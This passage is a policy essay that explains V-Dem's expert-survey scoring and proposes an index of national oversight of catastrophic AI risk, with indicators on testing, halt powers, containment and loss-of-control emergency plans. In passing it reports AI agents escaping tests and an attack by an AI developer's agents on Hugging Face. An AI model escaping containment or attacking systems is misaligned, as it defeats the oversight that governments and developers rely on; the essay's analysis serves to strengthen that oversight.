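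In practice the model estimates the countries' positions, the thresholds and the reliabilities together from the ratings. V-Dem draws 1,800 plausible values for each country's position in each year and publishes their median as the score, along with the narrowest range that contains 68% of them. In the example, suppose the thresholds are known and z is initially assumed to follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Ratings of 3 and 2 would then give an estimate of about 0.65 and a 68% range from about 0.1 to 1.2. The estimate is below the true value of 1 because two ratings aren't enough to outweigh the initial assumption.

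### Putting countries on one scale

The thresholds are known in the example, but V-Dem has to estimate them, and most of its experts rate only one country. If an American expert gives the United States a 3 and a Chinese expert gives China a 2, the two ratings alone can't show whether American oversight is better or the Chinese expert is stricter.

V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period. It has about 600 of these "bridge coders", roughly 12% of its experts. When one person rates both Germany and Poland, the ratings show how the two countries compare on that person's scale, which also helps to calibrate the other experts on each country. But few people know two countries well enough to do this, and some pairs of countries are more useful to link than others. *Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys* (Pemstein,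 Tzelgov and Wang, 2015) develops search methods for choosing the most useful links.

Anchoring vignettes fill some of the gaps. A vignette briefly describes an imaginary country, without a name or date, and gives the facts needed to answer a question. Any expert can rate it, and because everyone reads the same facts, differences in the answers mostly reflect differences in thresholds and care. V-Dem designs its vignettes to fall near the boundaries between categories, where the ratings reveal most about an expert's thresholds. It replaced about a fifth of them in 2018 because they worked badly.

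Vignettes and bridge coders compensate for each other's weaknesses. Vignettes link experts who have no country in common, but because the vignettes supply the facts, they can't test whether an expert knows what happens in a real ministry. Bridge coders judge real countries from incomplete evidence, but there are too few of them to link every country's ratings reliably.

Even with both, V-Dem can't fully solve the problem. When its model started every country at the world average, scores for the Netherlands drifted towards the middle in years when the experts considered political killings rare or non-existent. V-Dem now starts each country from its average rating, weighted by how confident the experts say they are, and the model adjusts the score where the data support it. This gives more sensible results, but where links between countries are sparse, the score stays close to an ordinary average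 and still reflects any differences in how strict the experts are.

### How many experts it takes

V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question in each country and usually recruits seven or more, because some drop out. If a country has only four, its score can move noticeably when one of them changes an answer. For most countries before 1900, V-Dem has only one or two experts, and the uncertainty ranges are much wider.

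The invented example shows roughly how much adding experts narrows the estimate. If every expert's answer pointed to the same stretch of the scale, the 68% range would be about 0.84 wide with five experts, 0.63 with ten and 0.45 with twenty. The middle categories are 1 wide, so five reliable experts could place a country to within about one category. Nearly halving that range would take four times as many experts. These figures assume that the experts' errors are independent.

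Nobody knows the true level of political killings in a country, so Marquardt and Pemstein tested the method on simulated data. They invented true values, generated ratings from experts with known faults, and checked how closely six versions of the model recovered those values. When experts were about equally reliable and differed only moderately in their thresholds, the plain average did about as well as the better models. When reliability varied so much that about 18% of the simulated experts used the scale in reverse, models with separate reliabilities and thresholds for each expert did better than the plain average.

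Marquardt and Pemstein (2021) repeated the exercise in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* with 1,445 simulated experts and several theories of how people choose a rating. The results were similar. Models like V-Dem's were as accurate as the average rating when errors were small and more accurate when errors were large, and their uncertainty ranges contained the true value more often than ranges built around the average. The median rating, which is less affected by unusual ratings, mostly did worse than the average.

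The model is a fairly safe choice, but its benefits are limited. On real data about political killings, its scores correlated highly with plain averages. Its main advantage there was narrower uncertainty ranges, which are an improvement only if the model's assumptions hold.

### Whether experts share a bias

One of those assumptions is that experts are right on average once the model has allowed for thresholds. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model "largely assumes away" any other systematic bias. The simulations make the same assumption, so they can't test it.

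Expert ratings showed democracy declining around the world. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, used measures that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Experts may have become more pessimistic, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. Little and Meng did not rule out a real decline, but argued that the existing evidence didn't establish one.

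Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, replying for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of democracy and have measurement problems of their own. They also found little evidence that growing pessimism explained the trend.

The reply seems right that election results are too narrow a check, since a leader can silence the press and still lose an election. But V-Dem's ratings can't settle the matter by themselves. Of the expert traits the project has tested, including age, sex, education and opinions, only country of origin consistently predicted ratings, with domestic experts harsher than foreign ones. Comparing experts in this way can't reveal an error that they all make.

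Errors that experts share distort comparisons only if they vary by country or over time. If every expert overrated every country by the same amount every year, the comparisons would stay the same. But after the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for example, experts might rate every AI regulator lower even though no regulator had changed. Repeating the same vignettes each year would show whether experts had become stricter about identical facts. It wouldn't show whether they had become too pessimistic about what real regulators were doing, because a vignette gives experts the facts to rate.

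### Three questions about frontier oversight

An expert survey on frontier oversight could start with one question each on finding, limiting and responding to catastrophic risk:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When public evaluators ask a developer for access to an unreleased frontier model, what do they usually get? | Nothing | Limited access shortly before release | Full access before release | Full access before wide use inside the company |
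| If a public test found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, and the developer wanted to release it anyway, what would the government do? | Nothing | Ask for a delay but accept a refusal | Order a delay but give way before anyone had fixed the problem | Block the release until a new test showed that the problem was fixed |
| If an AI agent escaped its developer's control, how soon would the government know and order a shutdown? | After months, or never | Within weeks | Within days | Within hours |

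The answers describe actions or times because words like "probably" leave more room for personal thresholds. A vignette for the second question might describe a testing institute that warns a minister about an AI model. The minister calls the company, which waits two weeks and then releases the model with a new filter that the institute has not tested. Some experts would choose category 2 and others category 3, and the split would help in estimating their thresholds.

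The second and third questions are harder than most of V-Dem's because they are about what a government would do, while V-Dem's experts mainly judge what has already happened. The American order suspending Claude Fable 5 is one of the few real cases. One expert could take it as good evidence that the United States would block a dangerous model, and another could dismiss it as a matter of export policy. They would disagree about how to interpret the case, so agreeing on what the categories mean wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

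Data would also be scarce. With four categories, the model has to estimate three thresholds and a reliability for each expert on each question. V-Dem's experts often rate more than a century of a country's history, while public institutes for testing frontier AI date only from 2023. V-Dem also treats a period in which no expert changes an answer as a single observation, because repeated answers would otherwise make experts look more reliable than they are. Three years without a changed answer would therefore count as one rating, which isn't enough to estimate four numbers. Eight or ten vignettes per question would help a lot, and so would bridge coders. Five host jurisdictions form only ten pairs, so a publisher could look for a bridge coder for each pair.

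Linking each year's score to the year before would be a poor way to make up for scarce data. When V-Dem tried this, Germany's good post-war record raised its scores for the years of the Holocaust. Oversight of frontier AI can also change overnight, when a new president revokes an order or a court strikes down a law.

### Who could answer

V-Dem started with 100 to 200 potential experts per country. It normally wants at least three of the five experts on each survey to be nationals or permanent residents, and it rejects people with close ties to political parties or senior officials. A similar rule for AI would also exclude developers' employees and shareholders. This would rule out many of the best-informed people, because those who know how a government deals with frontier developers are mostly its own officials, the developers' policy staff, and evaluators who depend on developers for access.

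When V-Dem can't find impartial experts, it looks for a group with varied political views. An AI survey could likewise combine former officials, former laboratory staff, independent evaluators and critics of the industry, and publish how the groups' answers differ. It could also add people who know somewhat less than the leading experts, since Pemstein and colleagues cite research finding that this improves estimates. That works only if they have some knowledge of their own, so an academic who follows the regulator through the newspapers may add little.

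V-Dem keeps its experts' identities secret, partly to protect them and partly because governments have reasons to influence the ratings. Secrecy works with thousands of experts, but if only eight people in a country know enough to answer, an official who dislikes the score could guess who they were. The risk would be greatest in China, where an expert might well give a flattering answer or decline to take part.

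Secrecy is also the best reason to ask experts. A former official may be able to say that a government would choose category 2 without revealing the case that convinced her. Like METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, a survey could report insiders' conclusions when their evidence has to stay private, and it could collect them from several people. But a confidentiality agreement might forbid even a rating, and readers couldn't check the evidence behind the ratings.

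The model could also discount the one expert who knows the truth, because it estimates reliability largely from how well an expert's ratings fit the others'. Suppose four academics think a regulator would act, but a former insider knows that ministers have privately promised never to block a release. If the insider's ratings often differ from the academics', the model may treat them as noise. If they are consistently lower, it may attribute the gap to the insider being a strict rater. An index publisher should therefore read the written reasons behind outlying ratings before trusting the combined score.

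Adding experts doesn't remove errors that they share. Suppose 20 experts all rely on the same public reports, which typically put their view of a country off by 0.5. In the earlier example, the model's standard deviation would be about 0.23, less than half the real typical error of a little over 0.5. The error would also differ by country, because experts have more reasons to think well of a government that publishes many test results.

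### Existing surveys and language models

Existing surveys of AI governance could supply some of the ratings for such a model. Several of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade each company, which gives more overlap than V-Dem usually has. If the institute released the individual grades without names, researchers could estimate which reviewers are strict and put a range around each company's score. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers countries, but its reviewers check a researcher's answers instead of rating the country independently, so its final answers are less useful for measuring disagreement. V-Dem's own digital society survey covers the politics of the internet and social media.

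Language models already do some of the coding, as in Stanford's count of AI laws. They are fairly well suited to classifying legislation because the answer is in the text. Written sources usually don't show whether a minister would give way to a developer, so a model asked to rate this would mostly summarise public opinion about the government.

A language model could rate every country, which would make it an ideal bridge coder if it applied the same thresholds everywhere. Vignettes could test this, for example by changing only the country's name to see whether the rating changes. But running one model twenty times would not replace twenty experts, because every run shares the same training data and blind spots. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. Another problem is that the best models are developed by the companies whose oversight the survey would measure.

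Maerz and Weidmann propose a more modest role for language models in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*. V-Dem's experts give ratings without recording the facts behind them. Under the proposal, language models would prepare background facts with references for each country, year and question, and the experts would verify and rank those facts. The paper outlines a pilot using the 2026 edition of V-Dem's data.

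The same approach would suit frontier oversight. A language model could compile a file of every public case in which a government tested, delayed or suspended a frontier model, and each expert could mark the cases that shaped their rating and add any that were missing. Readers could then see which part of a score rested on public events and which on an expert's private knowledge. Experts should probably give a first rating before they open the file, because a missing case could skew all their ratings in the same direction.

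## What a catastrophic-risk index would need

An index of national control over catastrophic AI risk would measure only a government's oversight of the frontier AI that companies train, run or release under its authority. No publisher has built exactly this kind of index. The design here is a proposal, and parts of it would probably need to change after a first attempt with real data.

A catastrophic-risk index would give a country no points for computing power, AI graduates, research papers or ethics codes. Companies' voluntary practices would count only if the state could make a company continue them. Exposure would only determine which jurisdictions get the full assessment, so hosting an AI developer would not lower a score. The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom clearly belong in that group, and few others do. The index would score other jurisdictions only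 on incident response, since any country can be a victim. Researchers can't see inside military programmes, so a publisher should mark them "not assessed" rather than omit them.

### On paper, in force and used

Anti-money-laundering assessments are a good precedent for judging rules and results separately. Assessors for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards in that field, check whether a country has the laws that its 40 recommendations call for. They separately rate how effective the country's efforts are on 11 outcomes. FinIntegrity explains that this second rating requires assessors to judge how far the country achieves the outcomes, rather than tick off requirements. CoinGeek, a trade site, reports FATF figures of 76% for compliance with the recommendations but only 21% for effectiveness.

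An AI index could use three levels:

- A rule is on paper when a government or legislature has published the text but nobody has to obey it yet. Bills, voluntary codes and laws with a later start date belong here.
- A rule is in force when it binds developers today and a named authority can apply it.
- A rule counts as used when a dated record from the past two years shows the authority applying it to a frontier developer or model. For emergency powers, a full rehearsal by the responsible officials is enough.

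The EU's power to demand information from frontier developers has been enacted, become enforceable and been used. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for these developers until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

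In the United States, several comparable powers are only proposed, and some have no published text. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and a government power to block unsafe models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the draft would have earned no points in the index at that time.

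Speeches would also earn no points. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. China would earn points only for the plans and rules that officials wrote to carry this out.

An action should count toward the top level only if it concerns catastrophic risk, so blocking a chatbot over a privacy breach would not qualify. A regulator that gets problems fixed without a formal order should also be able to reach the top level, provided it publishes a dated account of what it asked for and what the developer changed. This matters for the EU, because the European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice".

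If the publisher wants numbers, it could give a country 10 points for having no rule, 20 for a rule that exists only on paper, 60 for one in force and 100 for one that has been used. The size of the gaps is a judgement, and a bill gets few points because it protects almost nobody.

### Fourteen indicators

| Indicator | On paper | In force | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of frontier systems** | | | |
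| 1. Notice of training | A bill or voluntary scheme | Developers must tell an authority when they start work on a frontier model | Dated notices, or a published count of them |
| 2. Reports on internal use | A bill or voluntary scheme | Developers must report how they use and monitor unreleased models | A regulator's summary of the reports and its checks on them |
| 3. Whistleblower protection | A bill or company policies | A statute protects staff and overrides agreements that silence them | A published count of cases, or a court ruling |
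| **Binding duties before and after release** | | | |
| 4. Risk assessment and mitigation | A voluntary code | A duty that applies before wide internal use, before release and after major updates | An official finding on a named model |
| 5. Containment of tests and agents | Official guidance | A binding standard for internal tests and for agents on company systems | An inspection, or a penalty after an escape |
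| 6. Security of model weights | Official guidance | A duty that names the attackers a developer must be able to stop | A mock attack that the state ordered or reviewed |
| **Independent testing** | | | |
| 7. Access to models | A voluntary agreement | A legal right to test before release | A test of a named model, with the date access began |
| 8. Public evaluators | An announced budget | Qualified staff in post, with secure computing | Completed tests of most new frontier models |
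| 9. Response to findings | A bill or voluntary promise | Developers must answer findings and allow a retest | A case in which a finding changed a release |
| **Power to halt or restrict** | | | |
| 10. Blocking or withdrawing a model | A bill | A named official can act at once on published grounds, and a court can review the order afterwards | An order, a binding commitment from a developer, or a rehearsal |
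| 11. Stopping training or internal use | A bill | The same power over models that only the developer uses | The same evidence, for an unreleased model |
| **Incident response** | | | |
| 12. Incident and near-miss reports | A voluntary channel | A duty to report, with a deadline in hours or days | Dates on which the developer found a problem and told the state |
| 13. Emergency plan for loss of control | A draft plan | An adopted plan that gives named officials the powers they need | An exercise or real response, with published lessons |
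| 14. Cross-border warning | A joint declaration | An agreement with contact points and deadlines | A dated warning to another government, or a joint exercise |

The index needs indicators 2, 5 and 11 because the best-known near misses of 2026 began inside companies. These indicators may be hard to score, as the EU shows. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office wants to know whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape a test. Until a court settles this, the EU's score for indicator 5 should be a range.

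Government preparedness plans and company frameworks both cover the security of model weights. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect both the weights and the techniques behind them. Indicator 6 follows the nuclear field's practice of specifying the attackers first.

A right to test is also weaker if a regulator can use it only once something looks wrong. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the EU's sequence of powers. The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with access to source code. Under Article 93 it can then require fixes or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.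 These powers are serious, but they seem better suited to following up a concern than to testing every frontier model before release.

Staff numbers matter as much as legal access. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The two figures may not cover quite the same jobs, but the gap is large.

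Indicator 10 requires published grounds and court review because officials could otherwise use halt orders to punish companies they dislike. Without those conditions, the most authoritarian government would tend to get the best score. The review has to come after the order takes effect, so that a developer can't keep a dangerous model online through a year of appeals.

### What an emergency plan should contain

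Proposals for government preparedness go back at least to Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), who wanted the US government to be able to detect and prepare for urgent AI threats to national security. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is more useful for writing an indicator because it divides the work into steps: detecting the incident, verifying it, containing it, neutralising the threat and recovering.

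He also separates two kinds of incident that need different plans. When many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, a state needs circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. When a system works deliberately against human control, officials need escalating measures, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks, data centres or even power supplies, and the authority to use them.

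Neutralising the threat is the step a drill is most likely to skip. If officials restore the network while a copy of the AI system survives somewhere, they face the same threat again. To earn full marks on indicator 13, an exercise should therefore continue past the shutdown to the decision to restore the network.

The World Internet Conference found that around 40% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for incident response. To qualify, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI, an exercise or a real response, and some record of coordination, review or recovery. That structure is sound, but the exercise can cover any AI scenario, catastrophic or not. Think tanks run more relevant exercises. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council's top officials during an AI crisis. An index should count a simulation like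 this only if the officials who would make the decisions take part and publish what they changed afterwards.

### Combining the scores

Suppose State A scores 90 on knowledge, 90 on duties, 90 on testing and 10 on the power to halt, while State B scores 60 on all four. (The fifth head can wait, to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Rule | State A | State B | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 60 | One safeguard can do another's work |
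| Geometric mean | About 52 | 60 | The safeguards form a chain |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | An opponent can pick the weakest point |

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, here the fourth root because there are four scores:

(90 × 90 × 90 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 52

Caperna (2023), in *Step 6 Aggregation methods*, calls the geometric mean the first option that lets high scores offset low ones less than an arithmetic mean does. The UN's Human Development Index is the usual example of a switch from the arithmetic to the geometric mean. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, note that the geometric mean penalises uneven scores.

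How an index combines its scores for different safeguards should depend on how those safeguards connect. An average suits safeguards that provide the same information, because one can make up for another's failure. For example, whistleblowers can tell a regulator what a developer failed to report.

Stopping a dangerous release is different because every step has to work. Officials must know about the model, a duty must apply, a test must reveal the danger, and someone must give the order. If the scores were the percentage chances that each step works, independently of the others, State A would succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 of the time, or about 7%. State B would succeed 0.6⁴ of the time, or about 13%, so scoring 60 on everything may still be a poor result. The geometric mean ranks the two states in the same order as this calculation, unlike the average. Real scores aren't probabilities, so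 the calculation supports using the geometric mean but not the exact numbers.

Using the lowest score makes sense when someone is looking for the weakest safeguard. A thief who can't get past the guards will try the network, so strong guards don't make up for a weak network. Accidents aren't aimed at the weakest safeguard, and if each route has a fixed chance of leading to one, an average weighted by those chances is the better estimate.

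For the five heads, this suggests averaging the scores within knowledge, because its sources overlap. It suggests taking the minimum within duties and within the power to halt, because a thief, a reckless developer or an escaping agent could exploit the weakest rule. Testing and incident response are closer to chains of dependent steps, so a geometric mean suits each of them, as well as the total across all five heads.

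The geometric mean also gives governments more reason to improve their weakest scores. If State A raised its score of 10 to 20, its total would rise by almost ten points. Raising one of its scores of 90 to 100 would add only 1.4. With an arithmetic mean, either change would add 2.5, and a minister would naturally choose the easier one.

The geometric mean and the minimum are both more sensitive than the average to errors in the lowest score. If State A's true score on the power to halt were 18 instead of 10, its geometric mean would match State B's. The minimum depends on only one cell of the table, which researchers may have scored incorrectly.

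The scale starts at 10 because a single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero. A starting point of 1 could equally represent having no power to halt anything, but it would lower State A's score from 52 to 29. A publisher should print the results under several aggregation rules and starting points, and should not rank two states whose order depends on which are used.

### The European Union and US states

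The EU should have its own entry. The Commission, rather than national regulators, enforces the AI Act against frontier developers and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Crediting each member state with this power would count it 27 times. Rost's index of preparation for artificial sentience lists the EU separately, with a score of 46.75, alongside Germany (42.30) and France (40.45).

France would then earn points only for what French authorities do themselves, such as employing evaluators or rehearsing an emergency plan, with the EU's result shown alongside. Member states vary a lot in how well they carry out EU rules. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), only eight had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. Market surveillance authorities mainly supervise other kinds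 of AI system, so the delay matters less for frontier models, but it is a good reason not to assume that all members follow through equally.

In the United States, a state law should count if it binds a frontier developer. If the law doesn't cover some frontier developers, the score should reflect the least protected case. The published result should list state and federal rules separately, because Congress can override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one proposal to do so, and the Senate draft would also do this. If Congress overrode California's SB 53 before a federal duty took effect, the American score should drop that day.

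### Ranges, updates, secrets and money

Two researchers should score every indicator independently, and the publisher should show a range wherever they disagree, the law is disputed or evidence is missing. Expert-judgement models could help where documents don't contain the answer. Suppose nobody outside State A's government knows whether ministers have a usable emergency power, so its score on the power to halt could be anything from 10 to 40. The geometric mean of its scores would then be between 52 and 73. State B's 60 is inside that range, so the publisher shouldn't rank either state above the other.

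An annual edition would be too slow. An edition with a cutoff date of 31 July 2026 would have described an EU without enforcement powers, and readers would have waited a year for the correction. It would be better to update a score within two weeks of a new law, order or court ruling, and to recheck every score each quarter. Records of a government using its powers should expire after two years, because the officials who once stopped a model may have left, and their successors may think differently.

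Some of the best evidence will stay secret. A small panel that several governments trust could read confidential test reports and state only which level the reports support. But each government would choose what to show the panel, and readers couldn't check any of it. Confidential evidence should therefore raise the upper end of a state's score range without changing the score based on public evidence, so that a secretive but competent state gets some credit without its claims being treated as proven.

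Keeping the index's funding independent is harder. Frontier developers and the governments under assessment should not pay for it. Foundations are the obvious alternative, but most of those willing to fund work on catastrophic risk already have views about it. Having several funders from different countries, each giving long grants and providing no more than perhaps a quarter of the budget, would reduce the pressure any one of them could apply. No funder should see the scores before publication.

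### The case against

Nobody knows yet what adequate oversight of frontier AI looks like. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about legal and policy measures because the effectiveness of those measures "remains uncertain". FATF's assessors can grade a country because they have 40 recommendations to grade it against. Without a comparable standard, an AI index would grade governments against its publisher's opinions, and if governments copied the indicators, a mistaken opinion could spread around the world.

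The publisher can reduce this problem by using only facts that matter on almost any view of the risk, such as whether an official can stop a release and how soon the state learned of the last serious incident. It should also never describe a score of 100 as safe. These steps don't make an indicator like pre-release testing reliable if the tests turn out to miss the capabilities that matter.

A simpler objection is that there are too few relevant states to justify an index, and this is mostly correct. Four or five jurisdictions are too few for statistics, and readers could learn more about each from a knowledgeable analyst's essay than from any table of scores. It is still worth asking the same questions about every jurisdiction each quarter, because essays tend to dwell on what a government has done, and a fixed list makes it harder to overlook what it hasn't done.

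People are right to worry about false reassurance, because a minister whose country scores 85 will quote the number and few listeners will ask what it leaves out. Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and no response plan helps with the second kind. A state could therefore score full marks on incident response and still be helpless in the case that most concerns the index's readers. Printing the exclusions next to every score would help a little, but probably less than publishers expect.

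Governments could also use the scores against each other. An American official might cite a low Chinese score as proof that agreements with China are worthless, and a Chinese official could use a low American score the same way. Worse, either could argue that because the other side's oversight is so poor, their own companies must develop advanced AI first. If researchers from both countries did the scoring and published their disagreements, the scores would be harder to dismiss as propaganda, though officials could still misuse them. Officials already make these claims without an index, and a public record would at least let people check them.

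Legislators have limited time, so an index that pushed catastrophic risk up the agenda could displace work on harms AI is already causing, and children whom chatbots are harming now might lose out. Stan reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee handling the draft AI bill, cancelled a session on it before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. The index's narrow scope would partly address this concern, since it would require very little of countries without frontier developers. Whistleblower protection and incident reports would also help with both kinds of harm. In countries with frontier developers, the two problems would still compete for legislators' time, and an index can't determine which deserves more of it.

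### A profile or a checklist

Most of these objections lose force if the publisher drops the total. An unranked profile would print the level for each of the 14 indicators, with its evidence, and stop there, much as the World Internet Conference does with its tiers. Part of the EU's profile for autumn 2026 might read:

| Indicator | Provisional level | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of training | In force | Developers must tell the European Commission once they know that a model in development will be among the most advanced |
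| Risk assessment and mitigation | In force | A legal duty, and formal requests for information since August |
| Containment of tests and agents | On paper or in force | The AI Office has asked developers about it, but lawyers dispute its authority |
| Public evaluators | In force | 36 staff in the evaluation unit |
| Blocking or withdrawing a model | In force | A power to restrict, withdraw or recall since 2 August |

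*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". That statement would not move the last row to "used", but an actual recall would. The profile can also include awkward details that a score would hide. For example, Yicai reports that the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. That complaint belongs beside the indicator for incident reports, whatever the law requires.

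A profile needs no weights, no starting point for the scale and no rule for combining levels. But 14 rows don't fit in a headline, so journalists may combine the levels themselves, and they would almost certainly use a plain average.

A pass-or-fail checklist is easier to remember. It might have five items: the state knows about every frontier model in training, can test each one before release, can stop its release, can stop its internal use, and has rehearsed losing control of one. A state would pass only if all five were at least in force and the rehearsal had been completed. As with the minimum rule, a government couldn't make up for a missing power with good paperwork elsewhere.

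But every jurisdiction might fail, and then the checklist would not distinguish one that lacks a single item from one that lacks them all. It would also depend more heavily than a score would on a standard of adequacy that doesn't exist. A government that passed could stop improving, and "passed" sounds even more reassuring than 85 out of 100.

The profile seems the better main product for so few jurisdictions. It could start with the five checklist items, each with its own result and no overall verdict, so that a hurried reader sees whether anyone can stop a dangerous model before seeing how many evaluators the state employs.
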